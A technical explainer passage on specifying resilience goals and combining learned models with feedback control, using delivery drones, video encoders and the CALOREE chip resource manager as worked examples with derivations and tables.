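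If the strip runs between two buildings, the largest tolerable gust is the figure to use. It covers every sequence of gusts up to that size, and an engineer can calculate it before the drone flies, but it doesn't show what happens after a stronger gust. The recovery margins suit test flights and incident logs, where a brief excursion is acceptable and a long one is not, perhaps because another drone will need the same air a few seconds later. Total loss suits harm that accumulates, such as late deliveries over a month. Bouvier and Ornik's ratio is meant to help a designer decide how many spare motors to fit to guard against a hijacking, which the other three measures would not do.

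A resilience goal should state how long the requirement applies, because changing the duration can reverse the ranking even under a single measure. When the requirement is extended from three seconds to seven, the heavy drone's slow corrections let the effect of the gusts build up, and its tolerance falls to 0.48, below the light drone's 0.50. With no time limit, the light drone tolerates gusts of 0.5 and the heavy one only 0.25.

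## How does a person's aim become a checkable goal, and what if goals conflict?

A clinic manager might want a drone to "get the medicine there even if something breaks". People understand this, but a computer can't check it until someone specifies the details.

An engineer might turn "get the medicine there" into "release the parcel within 5 metres of the clinic's pad, no more than 30 minutes after take-off". A flight log can show whether that happened, but not whether the parcel was still cold or a nurse was there to collect it. The engineer might also turn "something breaks" into "one motor loses up to half its effectiveness", which excludes a second motor failure and a false position signal.

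The engineer then needs quantities that the drone can measure. The drone can't directly measure its distance from the pad or its remaining energy. It estimates the distance from satellite signals and the energy from the battery's voltage and current. Every condition in the goal now concerns an estimate.

Next, the engineer separates constraints from the objective. In the standard form that Schoellig and colleagues use, the engineer minimises an objective $J$ subject to constraints $g \le 0$. The drone might minimise energy use, subject to arriving within 30 minutes and landing with at least 20% of its battery. This form expresses priorities crudely. The drone will, if necessary, use all the energy above its reserve to avoid arriving one second late, but it will use no extra energy to arrive in 20 minutes instead of 30.

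Finally, the engineer lists the settings the system may change, such as cruise speed, altitude and a choice of three routes. Everything else stays fixed. If the list has no "return to base" option, the drone cannot turn back, even when that is the only safe choice.

### Goals written into the program

In their 2019 vision paper, Bagchi and colleagues propose that programmers write all of this into the program itself. They want a language for this, in which programmers would also specify the range of measurable behaviour that counts as success. They reason that a system can detect and correct a missed goal only if someone has defined it.

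They trace the idea to an earlier project on self-aware computing. *SEEC* (2011), a thesis on that project's framework, describes how application programmers state the goals, systems programmers supply the possible configurations, and a decision engine chooses among them using control theory and machine learning. The thesis reports that, on a standard set of test programs, the framework achieved at least 1.65 times the performance per watt of a classical control system.

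Barati, Bartha and colleagues (2019), in *Proteus*, develop the idea further. Programmers who use Proteus declare goals in FAST, an extension of Apple's Swift programming language that Yang, Duracz and colleagues (2019) describe in *Language Support for Adaptation*. The declaration for a video encoder begins:

`intent x264 max(quality) such that performance == 30`

This asks for the best quality at 30 frames a second. The rest of the declaration lists the measures to observe and the "knobs", which are the settings the system may adjust. For the encoder these include the number of processor cores, from 1 to 4, and a search setting from 1 to 11. Each knob can have a default value, and the programmer can rule out combinations that make no sense. Yang and colleagues write the general form as

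$$\text{opt}\; f(m_0, \dots, m_n) \quad \text{such that} \quad m_c = g, \quad v_k \in D_k \text{ for every knob } k,$$

where "opt" is either "minimise" or "maximise", the $m$'s are the measures, $m_c$ is the one measure under constraint, $g$ is its target and $D_k$ is the list of values that knob $k$ may take.

Before deployment, Proteus runs the program with different knob settings and learns how they affect speed and quality. During operation, it measures the program over a window of iterations, compares the result with the target, and schedules settings for the next window. If the target is 40 milliseconds per frame and two settings take 30 and 50 milliseconds, alternating between them meets the target on average. Among the schedules that meet the target, Proteus picks the one with the best objective value.

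Barati and colleagues tested this on a 1,180-frame video that became much harder to encode at frame 670. A fixed configuration chosen by the learned model fell well below 30 frames a second after the change. With feedback, the encoder returned to its target speed with some loss of quality. In another run, they started with a model trained on unrepresentative videos. A simple combination of learning and control swung between too fast and too slow, but Proteus detected the bad model, built a new one and settled at the target. Proteus's guarantee of convergence is probabilistic and depends on the learned model's confidence intervals.

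This kind of goal suits a video encoder better than a drone. A drone that flies 10 metres left of its route for half the flight and 10 metres right of it for the other half is on its route on average. Requiring an exact value is also a problem, because a drone that could arrive in 25 minutes would have to slow down to arrive in exactly 30. Yang and colleagues leave safety properties to future work, and Barati and colleagues say that supporting several constraints would require extending the syntax to a logic. Signal temporal logic would be a natural candidate.

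A declaration can also fail to match its program. Yang and colleagues describe automatic checks for knobs that appear in only one of the two, knobs that the programmer never passes to the controller, and knobs that have no effect on the code under control. For example, an autopilot might never read its cruise-speed setting. These checks find broken connections, but they cannot detect whether the goal itself is sensible.

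### Goals that fail their author

Consider the goal "whenever the drone takes off, it delivers within 30 minutes":

$$G\,(\text{takeoff} \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\text{delivered}).$$

A drone that never leaves its pad satisfies this goal. Logicians call such a success vacuous. *LASA* (2025) formally defines a system as satisfying a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. A part can be tested by replacing it with "true" and then with "false". If the system passes both times, that part makes no difference. Replacing the delivery condition with "false" turns the goal above into "the drone never takes off", which the grounded drone also satisfies. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), this check is now standard in commercial model checkers, programs that test a formula against every behaviour of a model.

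Resilience goals are especially prone to this problem because they usually apply only after a perturbation. Any controller meets the goal "after a gust, return to the strip within 3 seconds" on a day without gusts. A fleet could report a perfect recovery record for a calm month, so a recovery rate means little without the number of gusts. *VerusEval* (2026) describes the same problem in software verification, where every program passes if the starting condition is impossible or the promised result is always true. The grounded drone needs a second goal that requires it to fly, such as "take off within 10 minutes of an order whenever the wind is below 12 metres a second".

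A goal can also omit a perturbation. If a drone's goal covers only a worn motor, a proof that the drone meets it remains valid during a spoofing attack but offers no protection against the attack. Analyzing the formula won't reveal this gap, so someone has to compare the goal with a list of what can go wrong. The vision paper's three classes (natural failures, attacks and unexpected inputs) are a reasonable starting list.

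Other goals use a proxy, a quantity that usually correlates with what the goal's author wants. Barati and colleagues measure encoding error using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the encoded picture with the original pixel by pixel. Suppose a rescue team is searching drone video for a person who fills 1% of the frame. The other 99% of the pixels are background, so an encoder could score well while blurring the person. Reported position is also a proxy, as the spoofed drone example showed.

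### Translating plain language into logic

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate goals from everyday language. Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which also has "always", "eventually" and "until" but uses true-or-false facts instead of numerical measurements. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two leading cloud models and a small translator that runs on the robot itself. The table gives the percentage of translations that were logically equivalent to the correct formula.

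| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Onboard translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot commands with numbered places and objects | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| Sentences with nested timing conditions | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

The onboard translator chooses from fixed options, so it always produces a valid formula. For the first and third tests, it answers set questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a certain place, and takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. For nested sentences, it builds the formula level by level in about 7.5 seconds, but a third of those formulas were valid and still had the wrong meaning. The rover commands were easier because the designers had fixed the 36 basic facts and eleven families of commands in advance. A drone operator could make translation easier in the same way by limiting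 the kinds of orders staff may give.

Requirements from real documents are less tidy. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 of them to six somewhat older models, which translated them correctly on the first try 63% to 83% of the time. Newcomb and Ochoa counted only two syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula omitted part of the requirement, in 29 it used a badly defined basic fact, and in 23 it could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

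One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. They often reversed the "if". A similar mistake for a drone would be to translate "the drone may fly low except over the school" as "if the drone is not over the school, it may fly low". This is wrong because a drone that flies low over the school does not violate it. The correct version is "if the drone is flying low, it is not over the school".

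Signal temporal logic adds numbers and units, which create more chances for error. "Within half an hour" has to become 1,800 seconds, and 10,000 feet has to become 3,048 metres. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass such conversions to calculation tools. When people checked 100 of its translations from English, they judged 53% correct, the same as for Claude Opus 4.7. General-purpose models often invented operators, made conversion mistakes or chose the wrong measurement. Because only about half the translations were correct, an engineer would still need to check and correct them.

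Even a perfect translator would face ambiguous sentences. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The robot may pass through A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to C, but not if it applies to the whole sentence. Their method keeps a formula for each reading, so that a system can show the user a sample route for each. This seems the most practical safeguard here, because a clinic manager who cannot read logic can still recognise a bad route.

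*FCP* (2026) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model may miss errors in the first one's formula. Testing the formula on examples is a better check. *VerusEval* scores a specification by whether it accepts results known to be correct and rejects results known to be wrong. An operator could likewise write down a few good and bad flights, including one low over the school, before requesting a translation.

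### Learning goals from data

Engineers can also infer a goal from recorded behaviour. In their 2026 survey *Digital Guardians*, Bagchi and colleagues describe methods that extract signal temporal logic formulas from data, and others that infer goals from human demonstrations. The second approach assumes the demonstrator acts close to optimally. If a skilled pilot always passes a mast at a distance of 8 metres, even though flying closer would save energy, the pilot is probably obeying a limit of about 8 metres.

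The data usually fit more than one rule. The pilot's limit might apply to all masts, only to that one, or only in wind. If all the examples show good behaviour, they fit both a formula that permits everything and one that permits only those exact flights. Bagchi and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They describe a cautious solution of keeping every constraint that fits the data and planning to satisfy them all, which is safer but may leave the drone with few permitted routes. They also note that data on catastrophic failures are very scarce, so inference is least reliable for the events that it is most important for a resilience goal to cover.

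### Slack and penalties

Even well-chosen goals can conflict when something breaks. A solver with strict constraints then reports that no solution exists, which is no help to a drone in mid-air. The usual remedy is to give each constraint a slack variable $s_i$, the amount by which the plan may break it, and to charge for its use:

$$\min_{z,\; s \ge 0} \; J(z) + \sum_i \rho_i\, s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(z) \le s_i.$$

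The resilient control problem of Chamon and colleagues has the same structure, with allowances that depend on the disruption.

The penalty weight $\rho$ determines whether the drone obeys a speed limit it could meet. Suppose a drone flies most efficiently at 15 metres a second, but the limit over houses is 12. Its controller minimises $(v-15)^2$ plus a penalty of $\rho$ for each metre a second over the limit. At 12, $(v-15)^2$ falls at a rate of 6 as speed increases. If $\rho = 4$, the drone therefore breaks the limit and flies at 13. If $\rho$ is above 6, it flies at exactly 12. A penalty this large is called exact, because the drone obeys the limit whenever it can. If a tailwind prevents it from slowing below 13.5, the problem with a strict limit has no solution, but the penalised one gives 13.5.

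Squaring the slack, which many engineers do to make the cost function smoother, loses this property. A small violation then adds almost nothing to the cost function, so the drone always breaks the limit slightly. With a penalty of $9s^2$, it flies at 12.3 even when 12 is possible.

### Battery reserve against delivery deadline

Now suppose an unexpected headwind means the drone cannot both arrive within 30 minutes and land with 20% of its battery left. It has three options.

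| Speed | Minutes late | Battery at landing | Shortfall in points | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 14% | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 2 | 18% | 2 | 4 |
| Slow | 5 | 20% | 0 | 5 |

When one point of battery is weighted the same as one minute of delay, the medium speed has the lowest weighted cost, although it breaks both constraints slightly. A strict ranking selects the slow speed if the battery comes first and the fast speed if the deadline comes first.

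The weighted choice depends on an exchange rate between battery and time that perhaps nobody has thought about carefully. The drone flies at the fast speed if a point of battery is worth less than half a minute, and at the slow speed if it is worth more than a minute and a half. Strict ranking needs no exchange rate, but it can be too rigid. If the drone could arrive on time with 19% battery or 40 minutes late with 20%, ranking battery first would make it arrive 40 minutes late to save a single point.

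In 2019, Censi and colleagues developed the rulebook, a more flexible form of ranking for driverless cars. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on one rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. The car then chooses a trajectory that no other beats. Whoever writes the rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. If neither the battery nor the deadline ranks higher, none of the three speeds beats another, so someone still has to choose among them.

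The operator can make the battery goal less rigid by splitting it in two. The top rule might be "never land below 10%", followed by "arrive on time" and then "land with 20%". The drone would then fly fast on the first day and arrive on time with 19% battery on the second.

### Deciding in advance what may give way

RELAX, a requirements language that Whittle and colleagues introduced in 2009, lets requirements writers mark which requirements may be relaxed. "The drone shall deliver within 30 minutes" might become "the drone shall deliver as early as possible", while "the drone shall not enter the airfield" stays absolute. The writer also records which uncertainty justifies the change and what the system can monitor to detect it. RELAX uses fuzzy logic, so a requirement can be partly satisfied. If a delivery at 30 minutes scores 1 and one at 60 minutes scores 0, a delivery at 35 minutes might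 score 0.83.

The "just good enough" recovery in *Digital Guardians* must also be planned in advance. Bagchi and colleagues describe recovery as switching from the normal system to a backup that keeps things running with reduced functions. The normal system must always be able to switch in time, which limits what it can do on ordinary flights as well as in emergencies.

The operator can use this requirement to set a number they would otherwise have to guess. Suppose the clinic's pad might be blocked when the drone arrives, and reaching the nearest clear field would take 16% of the battery. The top rule should be "land with at least 16%", not 10%. That rules out the fast speed, which leaves only 14%. The deadline ranks next, so the drone flies at medium speed and delivers the blood two minutes late.

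## How can feedback correct a learned model's mistakes?

A controller usually has to meet its goal with a model that is partly wrong. CALOREE, a resource manager, deals with this problem on a computer chip. Bagchi and colleagues cited it when they proposed pairing machine learning with control theory. It keeps a program running at a required speed on as little energy as possible by choosing which processor cores the program gets and how fast they run. *CALOREE* (Lafferty, Imes and colleagues, 2018) reports 60% fewer missed deadlines and 13% less energy use than the best earlier methods. The thesis behind that paper, *Statistical Methods for Improving Dynamic Scheduling and Resource Usage in Computing Systems* (Mishra, 2017), gives the design and its mathematics.

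### Why learning or control alone fell short

The chip in Mishra's main experiments has four large, fast cores and four small, efficient ones, each kind with more than a dozen clock speeds. Using more cores or a higher clock speed does not always make a program faster. STREAM, a test program limited by memory, ran fastest on three large cores at 1.2 gigahertz. At higher clock speeds, the chip overheated and slowed itself down.

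Mishra ran STREAM under two managers. The first was a learner that predicted the speed and power of every configuration (a combination of cores and clock speeds) and chose the most energy-efficient one that was fast enough. It found a good configuration and kept to it, which was all STREAM needed. The second was an adaptive controller, which measured the program's speed during the run and used the measurements to adjust both the resources and its own model, a straight-line approximation. STREAM's speed rises and then falls as resources increase, so the line was often wrong, and the speed swung above and below the requirement.

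A sudden change reversed the result. Mishra ran bodytrack, which follows a person's movements in video, and halfway through started a second program, STREAM, on one of the large cores. The adaptive controller could not detect STREAM, but it measured the drop in bodytrack's speed, so it raised the clock speed and moved bodytrack from four large cores to three. The learner had set its configuration at the start and did not measure bodytrack's speed afterward, so bodytrack stayed too slow.

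Running the learner again after every change would fix this in principle, but it takes too long. On a server, the most accurate learner needed about 0.8 seconds to estimate speed and another 0.8 seconds to estimate power, while a video program may have to finish a frame every few hundredths of a second.

### Dividing the work

In CALOREE, the learner describes the chip and the controller responds to change. The two are linked by a single quantity, speedup, which is the program's speed as a fraction of its speed with all resources. For example, if the controller outputs a speedup of 0.65, a table from the learner converts that into cores and clock speeds.

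When a program starts, the controller uses a generic model to manage it, and the learner specifies how many configurations to sample. The controller tries that many and sends the measured speed and power to the learner, which combines them with records of earlier programs to predict the other configurations. Mishra's best learner was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each program its own model but assumes that programs resemble one another. Predictions for a new program limited by memory therefore rely mainly on data from earlier programs of that kind. On a server with 1,024 configurations, this learner needed 20 samples to reach an average accuracy score of 0.97 for speed and 0.98 for power, where 1 is perfect. Measuring every configuration took more than five days for one of the programs.

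The learner then sends the controller its table and an estimate of its own error. The learner and controller can run on separate machines, and if the learner crashes, the controller keeps using the model it already has.

The table holds only the configurations that offer the best trade between speed and power. Mishra's example has four entries, with speed and power both given as fractions of their values at full resources:

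| Entry | Speedup | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (idle) | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 (all resources) | 1 | 1 |

To deliver a speedup of 0.65, the controller looks up the nearest entries on either side, 0.2 and 0.8, and divides the time between them. If $h$ is the share of time in the faster one, then

$$0.8\,h + 0.2\,(1 - h) = 0.65, \qquad h = 0.75.$$

The program spends 75 of every 100 milliseconds in entry 2 and the other 25 in entry 1, so its average power is $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.47$. Running at full speed 65% of the time and idling otherwise would give the same average speed at an average power of about 0.65, so the schedule saves more than a quarter of the energy. Proteus alternates between settings in a similar way.

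Two neighbouring entries are always enough, because mixing configurations gives a weighted average of their speeds and powers, and the lowest-power mix for a given speed lies on the straight line between two neighbours. The lookup therefore takes the same short time regardless of how many configurations the chip has.

### How wrong can the model be?

Let $b$ be the program's base speed, which is its speed with all resources, and let $s_t$ be the speedup the controller requests at step $t$. If the table is accurate, the next measured speed is $y_{t+1} = b\,s_t$. The controller compares each measurement with the goal $r$ and changes its request in proportion to the error:

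$$e_t = r - y_t, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + \frac{1-\rho}{b}\,e_t.$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the controller's pole. Substituting the second equation into the next error shows what it does:

$$e_{t+1} = r - b\,s_t = e_t - (1-\rho)\,e_t = \rho\,e_t.$$

A pole of 0 removes the whole error in one step, and a pole of 0.5 halves it each step. With a pole of 0.9, the controller takes 22 steps to cut an error to a tenth of its original size.

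Now suppose the table is wrong, and the program actually receives $m$ times the speedup that the controller requested. The measured speed becomes $y_{t+1} = b\,m\,s_t$, and the same substitution gives

$$e_{t+1} = \big[\,1 - (1-\rho)\,m\,\big]\,e_t.$$

The error shrinks only if the bracket lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the loop converges exactly when

$$0 < (1-\rho)\,m < 2.$$

It is therefore dangerous if the model underestimates speed, because $m$ is then greater than 1 and each correction is too large. If the model overestimates speed, $m$ is less than 1 and the loop still converges, but more slowly.

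For example, a video program might have a base speed of 60 frames a second, a goal of 30 and a current speed of 24, with $m = 3$. If $\rho = 0$, the bracket is −2, so each error is twice as large as the last and in the opposite direction. If $\rho = 0.5$, the bracket is −0.5, so the errors shrink toward zero.

| Step | Speed with ρ = 0 | Speed with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 42 | 33 |
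| 2 | 6 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 78 | 30.75 |

The machine cannot reach 78 frames a second, so the $\rho = 0$ program would alternate between full speed and a standstill. The controller with $\rho = 0.5$ settles at exactly 30, even though its model is still wrong by a factor of three. Feedback can meet the goal with an inaccurate model, provided the error stays within the range the pole allows. For $m = 3$, that requires $\rho > 1/3$.

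If the learned model is wrong by the same factor in every configuration, the error has the same effect as a higher base speed, $b$. CALOREE keeps re-estimating $b$ with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, which gives it another way to gradually correct such an error. Errors that differ between configurations are harder to remove.

In tests without interference, Mishra ran 20 programs with speed targets between 50% and 90% of the maximum. The averages show how much the pole matters:

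| Manager | Missed deadlines | Energy above optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner alone | 17% | 16% |
| Adaptive controller alone | 14% | 12% |
| CALOREE with the Bayesian learner | 5.5% | 4.4% |

With the same learner but a pole fixed at 0, CALOREE missed 45% of deadlines, far more than the learner did without any controller.

### Errors in the printed guarantee

According to Mishra's thesis, CALOREE converges with 99.7% probability if the pole is high enough. The approach is sound, but some of the printed formulas cannot be right.

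The control law has a minus sign where the derivation above has a plus. With the error defined as the goal minus the measured speed, a minus sign would slow down a program that is already too slow. The error would be multiplied by $2 - \rho$ at each step, so it would always grow, because the pole $\rho$ is below 1. The experiments worked, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint.

The lower limit on the pole has a more serious problem. If $\hat{s}_{\max}$ and $\hat{s}_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest predicted speedups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error, the thesis prints

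$$\rho \;\ge\; \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat{s}_{\max}}{\hat{s}_{\min} - 3\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \rho < 1.$$

If $\hat{s}_{\min}$ is greater than $3\sigma$, the fraction is at least 1 and the limit is 0, the setting that missed 45% of deadlines. If $\hat{s}_{\min}$ is less than $3\sigma$, the fraction is negative, so the inner maximum is 0 and the limit is 1, which is higher than any permitted pole. Mishra's example table falls into the second case because its idle entry has a speedup of 0.

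The accompanying proof starts from the condition $\rho > 1 - 2/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the factor by which the model is wrong. That agrees with the derivation above. Putting the thesis's estimate of $\Delta$ into this condition gives

$$\rho > 1 - \frac{2\,(\hat{s}_{\min} - 3\sigma)}{\hat{s}_{\max}},$$

so the printed version seems to have lost the 2 and turned the fraction upside down. For speedups from 0.2 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.02$, the repaired limit is 0.72.

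Even the repaired limit does not guarantee convergence, because one factor cannot describe errors that vary between configurations. Convergence then depends on how much the true speedup changes when the request changes. Suppose the table predicts speedups of 0.50 and 0.51 for two neighbouring entries whose true values are 0.45 and 0.55. Both predictions are within three standard deviations of the truth. Moving the request from one to the other should change the speedup by 0.01 but actually changes it by 0.10, so between these entries the loop behaves as if $m = 10$. With a pole of 0.72, each error there is 1.8 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign. The error would not grow indefinitely, because other nearby entries behave differently, but the program could keep oscillating around its target. If the true order of two entries is the reverse of the predicted one, no pole below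 1 makes the loop settle between them.

The figure of 99.7% is also too high for a whole table. It is the probability that one normally distributed error falls within three standard deviations. The chip has 128 configurations if each run uses only one kind of core, with four large cores at 19 speeds and four small ones at 13. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them fall within the limit is

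$$0.9973^{128} \approx 0.71.$$

For the server's 1,024 configurations, it is about 6%. Only the few configurations in the table affect the controller, which helps, but the table keeps those that look fast and economical, so it is more likely to include ones the model overrates. The multiplier would have to rise from 3 to about 4.3 to cover all 128 configurations with a probability of 99.7%, whether or not the errors are independent. Mishra suggests a multiplier of 6 for users who want more confidence, which would be ample if the errors are normally distributed.

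In practice, CALOREE uses the printed limit or a second value, whichever is higher. The second value comes from the gap between measured and predicted energy efficiency, where efficiency is speedup divided by power:

$$\beta = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{5}\left|\frac{\bar{s}}{\bar{p}} - \frac{\hat{s}}{\hat{p}}\right|\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

Bars mark measurements and hats mark predictions. A gap of 5 gives a pole of 0.46, and no gap gives 0. Mishra found that this value was generally the higher one, so it probably set the pole most of the time in the experiments. It is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can miss an error in predicted speed. If a configuration gives three times the predicted speed at three times the predicted power, its efficiency is exactly as predicted. The pole then stays at 0 with $m = 3$, and the loop diverges until the other estimates adjust.

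### What happened when a second program started

The test closest to a resilience goal changes conditions during the run. Mishra, Imes and colleagues ran such a test in *Controlling AI Engines in Dynamic Environments*, using 12 programs from mobile and embedded computing. Each program had to process a stream of inputs, finishing each input by a deadline. One fifth of the way through, the researchers started a second program on one of the large cores.

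Researchers compared CALOREE with several learners, including one based on the method Netflix used to predict which films a viewer would like. They also tested a conventional controller tuned for the average case, a self-tuning adaptive controller, and a policy of using every core until the work was done, then idling. They used a brute-force search to find the best possible schedule as a benchmark.

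CALOREE with the Bayesian learner missed an average of 20% of deadlines, compared with 40% for the adaptive controller. Some deadlines were impossible to meet, and the best possible schedule missed only two percentage points fewer. CALOREE also used the least energy of any method tested, 6% more than the best possible schedule. Every learner did better with the controller than without it.

An earlier version of the experiment, in Mishra's thesis, started the second program halfway through and had similar results. CALOREE again missed 20% of deadlines, this time five percentage points more than the best possible schedule, and the adaptive controller missed half.

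These results are good evidence for feedback but weaker evidence for learning during a disturbance, because CALOREE uses its learner only once, at launch. When the second program took over part of a large core, the true speeds changed but most of the estimates in the table stayed the same. The controller could request more speedup until the deadlines were met again, and it corrected the estimates for configurations it measured. But if the most efficient configuration was now one that the learner had left out of the table, the controller could not choose it. The stated probability of convergence also assumes that errors are centred on zero, and a new program competing for memory can shift many of them in the same direction.

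An average of missed deadlines also leaves out most of what a resilience goal should state. A program could miss 20% of its deadlines in one long burst and then run perfectly, or miss every fifth frame indefinitely. Recovery and durability margins would distinguish the two. The disturbance was also fairly mild, since all the cores kept working and the speed measurements stayed correct.

### Changing the controller during operation

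Feedback can also show when the learned model has become outdated. Hoffmann, Teichner and Vear (2024), in *Combined Learned and Dynamic Control System*, a patent assigned to the University of Chicago, acknowledge that a controller like CALOREE's may perform poorly when conditions differ greatly from those in its training data. They add an "over-controller" that monitors the results and can change the pole or target, start a new round of learning, or switch to a different type of model. One over-controller could also coordinate several others, such as those for an electric car's battery and motor.

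Adding a second loop creates a stability problem. If the over-controller moves the target by up to $d$ at each step, the lower loop's error no longer fades to zero and can remain as large as $d/(1-|q|)$, where $q$ is the factor that multiplies the error at each step. In the video example with $\rho = 0.5$, this limit is $2d$. The over-controller therefore needs to act much less often than the lower loop, or in much smaller steps.

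Changing a configuration may also disrupt the service. CALOREE can switch cores many times a second, but reconfiguring a database may slow it down or make some data briefly unavailable. Bagchi and colleagues describe SOPHIA, a database tuner that predicts the coming workload and changes the settings only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. Its choice depends on an accurate forecast, and feedback cannot undo a disruption that has already happened.

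Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, use learning to tune the controller instead of describing the system. Their prototype is a network of body sensors that send a patient's vital signs to a central processor. If the sensors report too often, they overload it. A proportional-integral controller sets the correction from the present error and the sum of recent errors:

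$$u_t = K_p\,e_t + K_i \sum_{j=t-W+1}^{t} e_j.$$

The second term keeps adjusting the system as long as any error remains. Caldas and colleagues fit curves to the controller's past performance and use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to choose $K_p$ and $K_i$. In their tests, the system always settled, with an overshoot and a final error below 3%. These measurements cover only the conditions they tried, so an engineer cannot use them, as they could a condition such as $0 < (1-\rho)m < 2$, to work out how much the sensors' behaviour could change before the chosen settings stopped working.

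### Controlling without a model

Some recent software avoids a detailed model of each machine. The 2025 paper *Taming and Controlling Performance and Energy Trade-offs Automatically in Network Applications* compares a general-purpose operating system with a specialised one. The two needed different settings for processor speed and for the delay before handling network traffic, but they responded similarly to changes, so a generic search could plausibly find energy-efficient settings on either.

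*Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) applies feedback to servers that run language models. Such a server first processes a user's prompt and then generates the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. A long prompt from one user can hold up the answers that others are already receiving. The controller limits how many prompt tokens the server processes per cycle. It multiplies the current limit $c_t$ by the target time $T$ divided by the measured time $\hat{L}_t$, then rounds down to a multiple of 128:

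$$c_{t+1} = \text{floor}_{128}\!\left(c_t\,\frac{T}{\hat{L}_t}\right),$$

within a fixed minimum and maximum. In one recorded step, a cycle took 57.51 milliseconds and the limit rose from 3,072 to 4,224 tokens, which fits a target of 80 milliseconds.

Rounding aside, if the time is proportional to the limit, this rule reaches the target in one step, like a pole of 0. It does not need a model that could become outdated, but it depends completely on its measurement. *Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* identifies this as the main risk, because the controller can move the limit in the wrong direction if the timer does not stop when the device finishes. For example, if a cycle takes 100 milliseconds but the timer stops at 40, when the processor has accepted the work but not completed it, the controller doubles the limit when it should cut it by a fifth. Feedback corrects a wrong model by comparing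 it with measurements, so it can make matters worse when the measurements are wrong, as with the spoofed drone.

### Slow learning above fast control

Larger systems often divide the work by how quickly each decision has to be made. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for cloud services. MAPE stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, a common pattern for software that manages itself. Every few minutes, a MAPE layer weighs cost against response time, decides how many virtual machines to run, and sets targets for simple feedback controllers below it. Machine learning supplies models and narrows down the options.

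The proposal restricts the feedback controllers to relationships that are not too complex and do not change too much. Adding a virtual machine or rearranging a program takes several coordinated actions, which simple controllers handle badly. The proposal came from a working group, and its cloud service example illustrates the design but does not test it.

Machine learning had become common in self-adaptive software by 2021. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviewed 109 studies of MAPE-based systems, and most of the studies used learning to update the rules for adapting or to manage resources. The review lists open problems that include improving the performance of the learning itself, managing its effects on the system, and handling goals more complex than those studied so far.

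By November 2026, a language model could fill the slow layer. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (Li, Lomonaco and Vaccarella, 2026) uses a small language model to turn a manager's written request into settings for a conventional controller. The manager might ask it to keep high-priority tasks on time without using the cloud. The model runs once per request, and a validator checks that its output is well formed and within the permitted values. The controller then acts every second without the model, so a slow answer from the model never delays it.

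Li and colleagues divide the work as CALOREE does, but they also keep training the model as new requests arrive and conditions change. They score each set of settings by running the controller with it in a simulator. The score is a gap, which is 0 if the settings are as good as the best that a long search could find and 1 if they are no better than the defaults. When they trained the model on one batch after another, the gap on earlier kinds of request grew by 0.23 to 0.26. When prices, capacities or workloads changed but the wording of the requests did not, the gap on the earlier conditions grew by 0.67 to 0.70. Mixing stored examples from earlier batches into the training kept the growth to 0.07 or less.

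Each new training example requires a search over one to two thousand simulated runs, although many of those runs can be reused. The language model runs again only when someone makes a new request or declares that conditions have changed. If a workload drifts and nobody declares it, the fast controller keeps using the old settings. It can still respond to growing queues every second, but only within limits that the language model chose for different conditions.

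## How can a system relearn its own dynamics and stay stable?

A drone that loses thrust in mid-air must detect the change itself and relearn how it moves while a controller built on the old model keeps it flying. A bad update to the model can cause a crash. Engineers can limit this risk by bounding the learned model's error and planning for errors up to that bound, or by choosing an update rule with a stability proof.

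### What a model error bound assumes

Engineers rarely learn dynamics from nothing. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues use, the model is a sum,

$$\hat{f}(x,u) = \hat{f}_n(x,u) + \hat{f}_l(x,u),$$

where $\hat{f}_n$ is what physics already supplies, such as mass, gravity and thrust, and $\hat{f}_l$ is a correction that the learner fits to the leftover prediction errors. How far anyone can trust the correction depends on the method.

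Linear regression is the easiest to follow. The toy drone's sideways movement in one step is $y_k = b\,u_k + w_k$, and the least-squares estimate of $b$ misses by

$$\hat{b} - b = \frac{\sum u_k w_k}{\sum u_k^2}.$$

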